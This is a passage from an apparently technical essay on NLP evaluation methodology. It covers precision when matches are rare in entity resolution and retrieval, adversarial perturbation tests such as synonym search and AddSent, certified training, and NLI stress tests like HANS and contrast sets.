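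Barnes, Miller and Dubrawski (2015), in *Performance Bounds for Pairwise Entity Resolution*, give a formula for converting precision from one ratio to another. If a share C of the pairs in a small labelled set are matches and precision there is P, then precision in a set where the share is C′ is

P′ = C′(1 − C)P / ( C(1 − C′) + (C′ − C)P ),

provided the error rates stay the same. A precision of 95% at 1:3 becomes 36% at 1:100.

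Errors can also compound, because many matching systems merge two records once they match, and the merged record then has more names and numbers on which a third record can match. In an experiment with synthetic data, Barnes and his co-authors tuned a system on 100 records. It was almost perfect on a test of similar size, but as they added new entities, false matches led to further false matches until the system had merged the whole dataset into one entity. Nearly perfect results were possible on the large dataset with different settings, so the model could tell the entities apart, but the settings it was tuned to suited only a small collection.

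### Why 1:100 and not 1:100,000?

Most matching systems start with blocking, a low-compute filter like the embedding models that select candidate duplicates. The matcher then classifies only the pairs that the filter keeps. Wang, Lin and colleagues chose a 1:100 ratio because a filter may keep up to 100 candidates for each record, often with only one real match among them.

In *A Critical Re-evaluation of Benchmark Datasets for (Deep) Learning-Based Matching Algorithms*, Papadakis, Christen and Kirielle (2023) show how this works on eight pairs of real databases. Their filter, DeepBlocker, turns records into embeddings and retrieves, for each record in one database, the K most similar records in the other. They used the smallest K that kept about 90% of the true matches. For the film and television databases IMDB and TVDB, K was 63, which reduced 40 million possible pairs to 322,434 and raised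 the share of matches from about one in 37,000 to one in 338.

However, 1:100 is not universal. After blocking, the share of matches ranged from 0.3% for IMDB and TVDB to 95.3% for two computer science bibliographies, DBLP and ACM, where one candidate per record was enough. Mismatches outnumbered matches by more than 60 to one in only two of the eight cases. Blocking also leaves mismatches whose records look alike. Wang, Lin and colleagues describe a procedure that takes mismatches from different products without selecting similar ones, so their 1:100 test may have a realistic ratio but mismatches that are too easy.

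### Rare matches are not always hard to find

Papadakis and colleagues mainly object that most matching benchmarks are too easy. Of the 13 popular ones they examined, only four were difficult by all their criteria. On six of the 13, a simple rule that matches two records when they share enough words reached an F1 above 80% with the best threshold. On a set of restaurant listings, word overlap was enough for a perfect score. On several others, the best learned systems made almost no errors.

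They suspect that some benchmark builders added or removed mismatches without documenting it. In the DBLP–ACM benchmark, 18% of the pairs are matches, compared with 95.3% after their own blocking. This suggests that the benchmark contains many obvious mismatches. Adding such pairs makes positives rarer without making the task harder, because even a simple matcher rejects them.

Their new benchmarks, made from the filter's output, confirm that the positive rate alone doesn't determine the score. Only 1.1% of the candidates from IMDB and TMDB, another film database, are matches, but the best system had an F1 of 92.6%. To score that high, it must have wrongly accepted fewer than one in 500 mismatches. On products from Amazon and Google, 7.4% of candidates are matches and the best F1 was 70.1%. For the retailers Abt and Buy, the share of matches fell from 10.7% in the old benchmark to 2.9% in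 the new one, yet the best F1 in the researchers' own runs rose slightly, from 89.3% to 91.4%. The new version has more than three times as many training pairs, which probably helped.

For products from Walmart and Amazon, the order of the systems changed. On the old benchmark, where 9.4% of examples were matches, EMTransformer beat Ditto by 85.0% to 58.0%. On the new one, where 1.8% were matches, Ditto led by 71.7% to 67.6%. This is only weak evidence that Ditto copes better with rare matches, because the new benchmark's training set was again much larger and the researchers ran Ditto without some of its features. Ditto's developers had reported 86.8% on the old benchmark.

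### Searching larger collections

A search engine compares each query with every document it holds. If the number of relevant documents stays fixed while the collection grows, positives become rarer. Reimers and Gurevych (2020), in *The Curse of Dense Low-Dimensional Information Retrieval for Large Index Sizes*, start from a simple formula. Let p be the probability that one irrelevant document scores higher than the relevant one. With n documents, and if their scores are independent, the probability that at least one irrelevant document comes out on top is

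1 − (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹.

If p is one in a million, this is 1% for 10,000 documents and 63% for a million. They also prove that, for randomly spread embeddings, p is larger when the embeddings have fewer dimensions, because a random vector is then more likely to fall close to the query. Real embeddings do worse than the proof predicts because they crowd into a small part of the space.

To test this, they took 6,980 real Bing queries and a collection containing all the relevant passages, then added other passages at random until it held 8.8 million. The score was mean reciprocal rank, which gives a query 1 if the relevant passage comes first, 1/2 if second, and so on, and 0 if it ranks below tenth. With 10,000 passages, an embedding model scored 89.0 out of 100 and BM25, a standard keyword search method, scored 79.9. With 8.8 million, BM25 was slightly ahead, 17.6 to 17.3. A second embedding model,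 trained with hard negatives, stayed ahead of BM25, scoring 28.6.

Because some of the added passages were probably relevant but unlabelled, Reimers and Gurevych replaced them with strings of random letters. With 100 million such strings, the better embedding model ranked one above the relevant passage for 7% of queries, while BM25 never did. Like BERT on Quora, the embedding model sometimes matched queries to unrelated text.

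Newer models still degrade as the collection grows. In *CoRECT*, Caspari, Dinzinger and colleagues (2025) tested four embedding models on 65 queries with ten relevant passages each. They included 100 hard negatives per query at every collection size and filled the rest with random passages. The scores give the share of relevant passages among the first 100 results.

| Model | 10,000 passages | 1 million | 100 million |
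|---|---|---|---|
| E5 | 84.2% | 75.4% | 50.8% |
| Jina V3 | 83.9% | 71.4% | 44.2% |
| Snowflake V2 | 82.0% | 74.9% | 53.4% |
| Snowflake V1 | 80.3% | 71.7% | 50.9% |

The smallest collection already included the hard negatives, so the fall comes from added passages that nobody chose for their difficulty. E5 is best on the smallest collection and Snowflake V2 on the largest, but their scores differ by less than three points on each, a small gap for 65 queries. Jina V3 drops from second to last by a clearer margin.

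Caspari and colleagues also compressed the embeddings to save memory. Reducing every number in E5's embeddings to a single bit raised its score by two points on 10,000 passages but lowered it by 11 points on 100 million. A developer who tested only the small collection would have concluded that compression did not hurt performance.

*FormBench* (2026), a test of patent search, found the same pattern in ten current models. As the number of irrelevant passages grew from about 23,000 to 749,000, OpenAI's large embedding model fell from 0.497 to 0.235 on a 0-to-1 measure of the top ten results. A version of the open model Qwen3 that the researchers fine-tuned for the task fell less, from 0.746 to 0.512.

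Missing labels make some of these drops look worse than they are. In *When More Documents Hurt RAG*, Subedi, Abdelaty and Sheshappanavar (2026) kept 32 queries and their source documents fixed and added other documents from Wyoming's transport department. As the collection grew from 54 to 1,128 documents, the share of the top ten passages that came from the right documents fell from 76% to 28%. They counted every passage from another document as wrong, even if it contained useful information. Their measure of whether the right documents appeared at all fell less, from 97.5% to 75%.

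*BrowseComp-Plus* (2025), a benchmark for AI research assistants, has the same problem with missing labels but also checks the final answers. When it expanded its collection from about 100,000 documents to 9.8 million, the accuracy of one assistant that used an embedding model for search fell from 10.4% to 7.1%. Missing labels can't explain a drop in correct answers, so the extra documents seem to have done some real harm.

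### Filters for rare content

Positives may be just as rare for a filter that checks single messages, rather than pairs, for abuse or dangerous requests. Suppose a chat service receives 10 million messages a day, of which 1,000 are dangerous requests. Its filter catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages. Each day it would flag 950 dangerous messages and about 100,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in 100 would be correct.

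For half its flags to be right, the filter could wrongly flag only about one harmless message in 10,500. As with the Quora detectors, a small curated test can't confirm a rate that low. A filter that made no mistakes on 1,000 harmless messages could still plausibly raise 30,000 false alarms a day. A test full of borderline but harmless messages, such as crime fiction and questions about medication, may also overstate false alarms on ordinary traffic, while a test of recipes and homework may miss the filter's mistakes.

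False alarms are fairly easy to measure on real traffic. Since almost every message is harmless, the share of all messages that the filter flags is close to its false positive rate. The two differ by at most the share of messages that are dangerous, here 0.01 percentage points. For a very good filter, even that difference is large relative to the false positive rate, and somebody has to read the flagged messages to count the false alarms. Recall is much harder to measure on real traffic because a random sample contains so few dangerous messages, so a curated set of dangerous requests is still useful for estimating how many the filter misses.

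Whether low precision matters depends on what happens to flagged messages. If the service blocks them automatically, users mostly care that it blocks 1% of harmless messages. If moderators read every flagged message, the main problem is the time they spend on the 100,000 false alarms.

### Testing each stage on what it receives

The service could instead send the flagged messages to a second, more careful classifier. That classifier would receive about 105 harmless messages for every dangerous one, compared with 10,000 for the first filter. This is close to the ratio in entity matching after blocking. If the second classifier confirmed 90% of the dangerous messages and 1% of the harmless ones, 46% of the final flags would be right. But the first classifier has already misjudged every harmless message that reaches the second, so the second may often misjudge them too. If it wrongly confirmed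 10% of them, only 8% of the final flags would be right. A random sample of harmless traffic can't show which error rate is closer to the truth, so the developer needs to test the second classifier on messages that the first one flagged.

As in duplicate detection, testing on all pairs suits the first stage, which selects candidates, but is too severe for a model that only checks those candidates. At the error rates inferred for Ditto on the open test, only about one in 11,000 of the pairs it flags as matches would be correct if there were 100,000 mismatches per match. If a filter first reduced that to ten mismatches per match, nearly half of the flagged pairs would be correct, assuming the remaining mismatches were no harder to classify.

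Even for the first stage, precision over all pairs can be the wrong measure. Only 0.3% of the pairs that DeepBlocker passed on from IMDB and TVDB were matches. That precision would be terrible for a matcher but is acceptable for a filter, because DeepBlocker removed more than 99% of the pairs and kept 89% of the matches. The share of matches kept and the number of candidates passed on are better measures of a filter. A matcher can't recover the matches the filter drops, so even a perfect matcher would find only 89% of all matches here, yet it would score 100% on a test made from the surviving pairs.

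## What do adversarial perturbations measure?

All-pairs tests use texts as people wrote them. In an adversarial test, a program or a person, called the adversary, tries to make the model fail by altering the text without changing the correct answer.

Jia (2020), in *Building Robust Natural Language Processing Systems*, distinguishes two opposite weaknesses that alterations can expose. A model is oversensitive if its answer changes although the meaning hasn't. One classifier correctly judged a film review negative when it contained the words "I've finally found a movie worse than", but positive when "found" became "discovered". A model is overstable if it misses a change that matters. One reading model correctly answered that Tesla moved to Prague in 1880. When an adversary added the sentence "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881" to the paragraph, the model answered "Chicago",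 missing that the new sentence is about another man and another year.

A test for one weakness reveals little about the other. A model that matches keywords loosely and ignores names and dates might handle synonyms well and still answer "Chicago".

### Searching for a harmful synonym

Even if the adversary may only swap words for synonyms, there are usually too many versions to try. Jia worked with IMDB, a collection of film reviews labelled positive or negative, in which the median review had 10³¹ permitted versions. He therefore used a search that imitates natural selection, adapted from one that Alzantot and colleagues published in 2018:

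1. For each word in the review, list its eight nearest neighbours in a set of word embeddings designed to keep antonyms far apart. Drop any that are beyond a fixed distance.
2. Try each neighbour in the original sentence, and drop it if a language model rates the new wording as much less probable than the old. The remaining words are the permitted substitutes.
3. Build a population of 60 altered versions of the review.
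4. Change more words and combine parts of different versions, favouring those that bring the classifier closer to a wrong answer.
5. Stop when the classifier makes a mistake, or after 40 rounds. If it has made none by then, count the review as correctly classified.

In the original method, each swap started from the already altered text, so the same word could change several times and drift from its first meaning. Jia allowed only one swap per word. Drift is a real danger with these word lists, because linking every word in the 50,000-word vocabulary to its neighbours puts 19,122 words in a single connected group that includes "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

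A convolutional neural network with ordinary training classified 89% of unaltered reviews correctly, but only 7.9% after a search for word swaps that would cause errors. Some reviews needed only one or two swaps, while one needed 15, including a change from "looked very cheesy" to "seemed supremely dorky". The search can miss swaps that cause errors, so 7.9% is an upper limit on the model's robust accuracy.

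Typos can do similar damage. Jia cites earlier work in which BERT's accuracy on a sentiment dataset fell from 90.3% to 45.8% when an adversary could make one single-character typo per text, and to 24.6% with two. Running a spelling corrector on the text first raised accuracy to 75.0% with one typo and 68.0% with two.

### A guarantee for every substitution

Certified training produces models for which researchers can also compute a lower limit on robust accuracy. Jia used interval bound propagation, which works with ranges of numbers instead of individual versions of the text. A neural network represents each word as a list of numbers. If the first number is 0.2 for "good" and 0.3 and 0.5 for its two permitted substitutes, the range is 0.2 to 0.5. The method then carries these ranges through the network's calculations. For instance, adding a number between 0.2 and 0.5 to one between −0.1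 and 0.4 gives a result between 0.1 and 0.9.

The method finally produces a range for the network's output. If an output above zero means "positive" and the whole range is above zero, the network must classify every permitted version of the review as positive. This proof is called a certificate. The ranges are often wider than necessary because they include combinations that no substitution produces, so a model may be robust on a review even when the method finds no certificate.

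To train a model that earns many certificates, Jia minimised

(1 − κ) × (ordinary loss) + κ × (upper bound on the worst loss).

The loss measures how wrong the model is on a training example, and the ranges give the upper bound. The weight κ, which was 0.8 on IMDB, determines how much the worst case matters.

| Training method | Accuracy after the search | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
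| Ordinary, plus four randomly altered copies of each review | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| Certified | 75.0% | 74.2% |

On the 1,000 test reviews, the robust accuracy of the model with certified training must lie between 74.2% and 75.0%, while the best of Jia's three ordinary models scored 9.6%. Jia summarises this gain as a rise from 10% to 75%. Training on random copies helped much less because they cover so few of the possible combinations. Certified training also lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89% to 81%.

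An early version of the certified model learned to rely heavily on names of films and actors that the adversary could not change. The adversary could only alter words in its 50,000-word vocabulary, which lacked many such names, and the names gave some indication of whether a review was favourable. Jia discovered this because the official test set covers different films from the training set, and the model did much worse there than on his development data. He then deleted every word outside the adversary's vocabulary before passing the text to the classifier. The episode shows that a model can become robust to a defined set of changes by relying on whatever those changes don't affect.

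### Adding a misleading sentence

To test for overstability, Jia and his adviser Percy Liang developed AddSent, which adds one sentence to the end of a paragraph from the reading test SQuAD. It has four steps, shown here for the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?":

1. Change the question so that it asks about something else. The program replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms, and names and numbers with similar ones: "What NBC division handles foreign television distribution?"
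2. Choose a false answer of the same type as the real one from a prepared list, here "Central Park".
3. Combine the two into a statement, using about 50 grammatical rules: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Have five crowdworkers each correct the sentence, and three others reject versions that are ungrammatical or contradict the real answer.

This leaves up to five sentences. The program tries each one on the model and keeps the one that produces the worst answer.

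Adding an adversarial sentence to each SQuAD paragraph lowered the average F1 of sixteen models published by 2017 from 75.4% to 36.4%. In the four models that Jia studied most closely, 96.6% of the new errors were answers taken from the added sentence. He attributes the problem partly to SQuAD, where every question has an answer in the paragraph, so a model can score well by picking the phrase that best fits the question without checking that the text supports it. BERT, a later model, did better, but its score still fell from 91.5% to 61.1%.

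A variant called AddAny does not require grammatical text. It starts with ten random words and replaces them one at a time with whichever words lower the model's performance most, which produces strings like "tesla move move other george". The average F1 of four models fell from 75.7% to 6.7%, compared with 31.3% under AddSent. But these strings exploit quirks of the model they were built to attack. The ones that AddAny found for BiDAF, a reading model, reduced its F1 to 2.7%, while another model, Match-LSTM, still scored 51.1% on them. When AddSent chose sentences to mislead BiDAF, both models scored 34.2%. AddSent therefore provides better evidence of a weakness that the models share.

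### Why people score worse too

Human scores also fell on AddSent, from 92.6% to 79.5%, but only 27.3% of the new errors came from the added sentence. Most of the others were probably ordinary mistakes.

The scoring rule turns ordinary slips into failures. For each question, AddSent counts only the worst result among up to five versions. Suppose a group of crowdworkers misses 5% of questions through carelessness, at random. If five groups answer the same unaltered question, the probability that all of them get it right is

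0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77.

Their worst-of-five score would be 77%, even though nobody had tried to mislead them. The models in this experiment always gave the same answer to the same text, so repetition alone would not have lowered their scores.

Jia also ran AddOneSent, a version that adds one approved sentence chosen at random. People scored 89.2% on it, 3.4 points below their result on the original paragraphs, while the sixteen models averaged about 47%. The large gap between people and models therefore doesn't depend on choosing the worst of several sentences.

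### Do the altered texts keep their meaning?

The definition of robust accuracy assumes that every permitted version of a text has the same correct answer. This is often false when a program alters the text. In *From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation*, by Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023), human annotators on average judged only 20.0% of texts valid when the attack used synonyms, 25.5% when a language model suggested words that fit the context, and 31.5% when the attack used typos.

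Chen and colleagues give the example of a favourable review that begins "I love the way that it took chances". An attack called BERT-Attack changed "love" to "hate". A classifier that labels the changed review "negative" is right, but the test counts this as an error. The method of Alzantot and colleagues changed the same opening to "I screw the way that it read chances", which hardly means anything. Chen and colleagues cite three earlier papers that also found many invalid texts, including the one that introduced AdvGLUE, a set of adversarial versions of the GLUE tests.

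Jia reports that Alzantot and colleagues had reached a more favourable conclusion about their method because people judged that the altered texts kept their original labels. The two findings are compatible if many alterations distort a sentence without changing its label. A review can become nonsense and still be recognisably positive. Someone who only wants to know whether a classifier gets the sentiment right may accept such a text, but an error on it is poor evidence that the classifier fails on ordinary paraphrases.

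Invalid perturbations could have a very large effect on measured robustness. Suppose, for illustration, that only 20% of the successful attacks on the IMDB classifiers were valid. The search lowered the ordinary model's accuracy by 81 points, but only 16 of those points would then be proven failures. Its accuracy against valid changes could be as high as 73%, and the certified model's about 80%, so the gap between the two models might shrink from 67 points to seven. It might shrink much less, because a search that had to avoid invalid texts could find valid ones that work just as well. Researchers would have to rerun the attack with stricter rules to find out, since deleting the invalid texts from the existing results could overstate a model's robustness. The certified model's guarantee of 74.2% would hold in any case, because it covers all the permitted changes, valid or not.

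Automatic filters only partly solve the problem. Common software discards an altered text if its embedding differs too much from the original's. Chen and colleagues object that this filter could remove a sentence containing "chancs" and "takke" that any reader would understand. They prefer to report results at several levels of alteration and give more weight to lightly altered texts, which their annotators more often found valid.

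AddSent is more reliable because people had already screened its sentences. Jia checked 100 cases where BiDAF failed and found only one in which the added sentence, which used "Islamic" in place of "Muslim", could count as an answer to the question.

### Does it matter how often such changes occur?

A valid alteration may still be one that hardly anyone would make. Chen and colleagues show how much this can matter in a test of a RoBERTa model. They used fixed rules, and no information about the model, to create at least 100 altered versions of each text. The model was right on 95.3% of the original texts. With the lightest alterations, it was right on 90.1% of the versions on average, but it got every version right for only 35.5% of the texts. With alterations twice as strong, these figures fell to 84.5% and 13.5%.

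The average score is more useful to someone whose users make changes like these at random. The worst-case score shows how many texts have at least one version that causes an error, and it depends on how many versions the researchers try. If each version had an independent 10% chance of causing an error, almost every text would have at least one error in 100 attempts. A third of the texts had none, so the errors must be concentrated in the rest.

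Jia, who also worked on the all-pairs tests, acknowledges that his perturbations and added sentences produced unnatural inputs. But some people alter text on purpose. Spammers disguise words to get past filters, and earlier researchers found that Google's tool for detecting hateful comments could miss "idiot" when it was spelled "idiiot". An attacker who finds a spelling that works can use it in every message, so it matters even if ordinary users rarely type it. The English can be awkward as long as readers understand it. Chen and colleagues therefore label each kind of change by who is likely to make it. They attribute synonyms mainly to ordinary users, irrelevant added sentences to attackers, and typos to both.

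A robustness certificate guarantees that a model is right on every permitted version of a text, so it doesn't matter how often each version occurs. But the guarantee covers only the permitted changes. A spammer facing a filter certified against synonym substitutions can add a paragraph or put the message in an image. Certified training makes an attacker's work harder, but it can't establish that a filter is secure if the attacker can change tactics.

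### When the model's answers vary

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of ChatGPT*, tested an early version of ChatGPT on AdvGLUE. The attack success rate, where lower is better, ranged from 18.0% on Quora question pairs to 39.9% on film reviews. ChatGPT did better than nine older models on all five tasks, though it beat Flan-T5 on the film reviews by about one example out of 148. These results are too old to show how current models perform. AdvGLUE is a fixed set of texts, so the researchers did not search for alterations that would mislead ChatGPT in particular.

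Large language models complicate such tests because they usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to different answers. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 99% of the time, whatever the wording. If a researcher records one answer to each of 100 rewordings, the probability of at least one error is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The model would then appear sensitive to wording, even though its errors have nothing to do with wording. Worst-case scoring puts it at the same disadvantage as the crowdworkers who made occasional slips.

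Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, propose comparing many answers instead of one. The researcher collects k answers to the original prompt and k to the altered one, and uses embeddings to measure how similar the answers are in meaning. If the alteration has no effect, an original answer should resemble the answers to the altered prompt about as much as it resembles other original answers. The method measures the difference between these two sets of similarities, then shuffles all 2k answers into two random groups B times and measures it again each time. The p-value is

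p = (1 + c) / (1 + B),

where c is the number of shuffles that gave a difference at least as large as the real one. A small p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce such a difference.

Comparing a model's answers before and after a perturbation requires no reference answers, so the test is easy to apply to open-ended questions such as requests for medical advice. But it detects changes rather than mistakes. A model passes if it gives the same wrong diagnosis both times, and may fail if it adds a useful detail the second time. To measure robust accuracy, someone still has to decide which answers are right.

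### Are hard negatives natural adversarial examples?

Jia compares adversarial examples to the hard negatives in all-pairs data. Almost any random web page is easy to reject as an answer to a given question. But to show the right page first, a search engine has to rank it above every other page on the web, including the most misleading one. This is much like facing an adversary who can pick a distracting page from the entire web, except that people wrote the pages for their own reasons.

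Both kinds of test also need a deliberate search. A random sample of synonym swaps will probably miss the few combinations that change a classifier's prediction, just as a random sample of question pairs misses most of a detector's false positives.

Jia calls the analogy loose because a model can get some negatives wrong and still have high precision, as long as it makes few false matches compared with the number of positives it finds. Under robust accuracy, a model fails on an example if it gets even one perturbed version wrong. The analogy is closest for a search engine that must rank the right page first, since a single irrelevant page with a higher score would displace it.

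High precision over all pairs also does not guarantee high precision for any particular question. A detector's false matches could all involve one question, making the detector useless to the person who asked it. And the test includes only the wordings that Quora's users typed. A detector could reject every non-duplicate and still miss a real duplicate if someone misspelled "Python".

In both adversarial and all-pairs tests, a search for a model's worst mistakes also finds wrongly labelled examples, because a correct answer to one looks like a mistake. In the adversarial case, these are texts like the review in which "love" became "hate". In the all-pairs case, they are the unlabelled duplicates that made the best Quora detectors look less precise than they were. Somebody has to read a sample of the apparent failures from either test before its score can count as a measure of the model.

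## What do targeted stress tests measure?

A stress test targets one phenomenon, such as negation or word order, while an adversary tries anything that might make a model fail. Researchers have built many stress tests for natural language inference, the task that the SNLI and MNLI datasets cover, in which a model decides whether a premise entails a hypothesis.

### Changing one word

Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg (2018), in *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences*, took premises from SNLI's training data and replaced one word to make each hypothesis. For example, "The man is holding a saxophone" became "The man is holding an electric guitar", which contradicts the premise if both sentences describe the same event. Replacing a word with a synonym or a more general word gave an entailment, as with "very sad" and "very unhappy". Every replacement word occurs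 in SNLI's training data, so none is new to a model trained on SNLI. Three crowdworkers checked each of the 8,193 pairs. The researchers estimate that people would get 94.1% right, compared with 87.7% on SNLI's own test set.

The models did much worse on this test than on SNLI. ESIM fell from 87.9% to 65.6%, a stacked sentence encoder from 86.0% to 62.2%, and Decomposable Attention from 84.7% to 51.9%. KIM, a version of ESIM that uses word relations from the WordNet database, fell only from 88.6% to 83.5%. A simple program that looked up the two words in WordNet scored 85.8%.

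These totals are hard to interpret because 7,164 of the pairs are contradictions. Always answering "contradiction" would score 87.4%, higher than any of the systems. Glockner and colleagues recommend the test only as a supplement to SNLI's. The results for each kind of word are more useful. ESIM was right on 96.1% of the pairs that changed a colour, 21.0% of those that changed an ordinal such as "fifth", and 3.3% of those that changed a planet. Its accuracy was 40.2% when the two words had never appeared together in a training contradiction and 98.5% when they had appeared together in at least 100. ESIM seems to have learned which words exclude each other largely one pair at a time.

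### Adding a phrase that changes nothing

Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018), in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, began with 100 MNLI examples that a leading model got wrong. They blamed 29% of the errors on misleading word overlap between the two sentences, 13% on negation and 5% on antonyms. They then wrote programs to generate six larger tests:

- **Antonyms:** replace a word with its opposite, as in "I love the Cinderella story" and "I hate the Cinderella story" (3,295 pairs).
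- **Numbers:** change a quantity in a sentence from an algebra problem, so that "350 pounds of cement" becomes "less than 750 pounds" (7,596 pairs).
- **Word overlap:** add "and true is true" to every hypothesis in MNLI's development data.
- **Negation:** add "and false is not true" to every hypothesis.
- **Length:** add "and true is true" five times to every premise.
- **Spelling:** put one typing error in the hypothesis.

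The survey *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020) credits Naik and colleagues with introducing the term "stress test". Annotators who checked samples from four of the sets agreed with 85% to 91% of the labels. The table gives accuracy on the genres the models saw in training. Random guessing would score 33%.

| Model | MNLI | Antonyms | Numbers | Overlap | Negation | Length | Spelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
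| Stacked encoder | 74.2% | 15.1% | 21.2% | 47.2% | 39.5% | 48.2% | 51.1% |
| Gated-attention encoder | 73.7% | 11.6% | 30.3% | 58.3% | 52.4% | 63.7% | 68.3% |
| RiverCorners | 71.3% | 36.4% | 30.2% | 53.7% | 49.5% | 48.6% | 66.6% |
| InferSent | 70.3% | 14.4% | 28.8% | 50.0% | 46.8% | 58.7% | 58.3% |
| Simple recurrent network | 70.2% | 13.2% | 31.3% | 57.0% | 51.4% | 49.7% | 65.0% |
| Bag of words | 63.5% | 6.3% | 30.3% | 53.6% | 43.7% | 48.0% | 60.3% |

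Apart from the bag-of-words model, the models perform about equally well on MNLI, but a single typing error lowered the stacked encoder's score by 23 points and the gated-attention encoder's by only five. The stacked encoder takes only whole words as input, while the gated-attention encoder also uses their letters.

### Rearranging the same words

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models trained on MNLI answer "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise. To test this, they built HANS, a set of 30,000 sentence pairs, by filling each of 30 templates with 1,000 combinations of ordinary nouns and verbs. The shortcut gives the right answer on half of the pairs. Some templates test narrower versions of the shortcut, in which the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise, as in "The doctor near the actor danced"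 and "The actor danced".

The hypothesis "The actor paid the judge" follows from "The judge was paid by the actor", but not from "The actor was paid by the judge". The two premises contain the same words, so a model that ignores word order must give both the same answer and get one wrong. A single wrong answer could have many causes, but a model that answers "entailment" to both versions across hundreds of such pairs is probably relying on the shared words. A model that always answered "entailment" would show the same pattern, but it would get only about a third of MNLI right, whereas BERT got 84%.

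All four models in the study, including BERT, were nearly always right when the answer was "entailment", but scored below 10% in most categories when it wasn't. HANS was hard for crowdworkers too. They scored 76%, while three linguists scored 97%. But the crowdworkers were about equally accurate on both halves of the test (75% and 77%), so they weren't using the shortcut.

BERT didn't always follow the shortcut. It was never right when the subject and object changed places, but it correctly rejected 49% of pairs like "If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced" and "The doctor resigned". A rule based only on shared words would have rejected none, so "BERT uses word overlap" only approximately describes what it learned.

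### Does a failure have the cause that the test names?

Researchers often treat a low score on HANS as a sign that a model isn't robust. *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025), for instance, uses HANS to measure a "blindspot" in the language model Llama-2-7B. This inference is sound only if the test items isolate the phenomenon they target, the result holds up across training runs, and the phenomenon occurs in the texts the model will receive.

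The negation test fails the first requirement. On average, the six models lost 23 points when Naik and colleagues added "and false is not true", but they also lost 17 points with "and true is true", which contains no negation. The models also answered "neutral" more often, whereas a problem with the word "not" should have made them mistake more pairs for contradictions. Naik and colleagues conclude that the extra words mattered more than the negation, because adding them made the two sentences less alike. A developer who responded to the low score by training on more negated sentences might therefore fix the wrong problem.

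Tests in which one answer is always right have a different weakness. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) calls accuracy on the non-entailed half of HANS "the key robustness metric" for reliance on shortcuts. A model that rejected every pair would get a perfect score on that half without understanding any of the sentences. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) reports a shift in this direction. Models fine-tuned on the text alone answered "entailment" for 94.7% of HANS, but adding a formal representation of each sentence's meaning swung the models towards "non-entailment", even for sentences with many words in common. Researchers have to look at both halves to tell a better model from one that merely answers "non-entailment" more often.

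### Same training, different result

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times. They started from the same pretrained BERT each time and changed only the order of the training examples and the random starting weights of the small classifier on top. On MNLI, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On HANS, they differed enormously:

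| Pairs that do not entail | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| All lexical-overlap pairs | 5% | 28% | 55% |
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Extra phrase ("The judge behind the manager saw the doctors") | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Passive ("The senators were helped by the managers") | 0% | 1% | 4% |

A researcher who trained BERT only once could have concluded either that it can't tell subject from object at all or that it usually can. The finding about passives is much more reliable because all 100 models failed on them.

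These differences seem to be more than noise around a single solution. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work which found that the models with high and low scores on these pairs form two groups, whose weights lie in separate regions of good performance. Performance is worse along the path between the two regions. The two groups may therefore have learned different rules that work equally well on MNLI.

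The lexical-overlap scores have a standard deviation of 12 points across runs. If two training methods are equally good and a researcher runs each once, the difference between their scores will have a standard deviation of about 17 points. Reducing the standard error of one method's average to three points takes 16 runs. *UNMASK* (2026), which proposes a way to find and remove shortcuts, reports an average of 54.3% on these pairs, compared with 9.5% for ordinary BERT, but that average comes from only three runs with a spread of 18.9 points. The improvement is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

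Each score describes one finished model, so someone who only wants to know about that model can ignore the other 99. The variation between runs matters for conclusions about BERT in general or about a training method.

### Do the examples occur in real use?

Negation is common, but people rarely end a sentence with "and false is not true", so a stress test can use unusual examples of a common phenomenon. *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts* (2023) accepts artificial tests as diagnostic tools but objects that they don't show how robust models are "in the wild".

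The HANS sentences are ordinary English, but MNLI contains very few cases where the shortcut fails. Out of 392,702 training pairs, McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 that support the shortcut and 261 that contradict it. When the shortcut applies, it is right 89% of the time, which is higher than BERT's overall accuracy on MNLI. Only one training pair in 1,500 contradicts it, so a model that got all such pairs wrong would lose less than a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy on a test with the same mix.

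However, crowdworkers wrote MNLI's hypotheses, and a real system may receive a very different mix of sentence pairs. For example, a program that checks news claims may get its articles from a search engine that looks for shared words. If the claim is "The senator sued the lawyer", the search might return an article about the lawyer suing the senator. Misleading word overlap could therefore be much more common there than in MNLI, and finding out how common would require a sample of the program's actual inputs.

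### Editing real examples

Contrast sets are a compromise between templates and natural data. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) recommend that a dataset's creators make small changes to real test items that usually change the correct answer. For example, one dataset has questions about the order of events in "Colonel Collins followed a normal progression once she was picked as a NASA astronaut". The researchers changed "once" to "before", which reverses the order. The edited sentence keeps the original's vocabulary and most of its quirks. The editors avoid using a model's errors to guide their changes, so that the test doesn't target one model's weaknesses.

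The researchers did this for ten datasets, none of them for natural language inference. Scores fell on all ten. On film reviews, BERT's score fell from 93.8% to 84.2%, and on DROP, a reading test that often requires arithmetic, scores fell from 79.9% to 54.2%. They also report consistency, the share of sets in which the model gets the original and every edited version right. Consistency was 77.8% on the reviews and 39.0% on DROP. Like robust accuracy, it allows no errors within a set. But the edits usually change the correct answer, so a model can't succeed by ignoring them.

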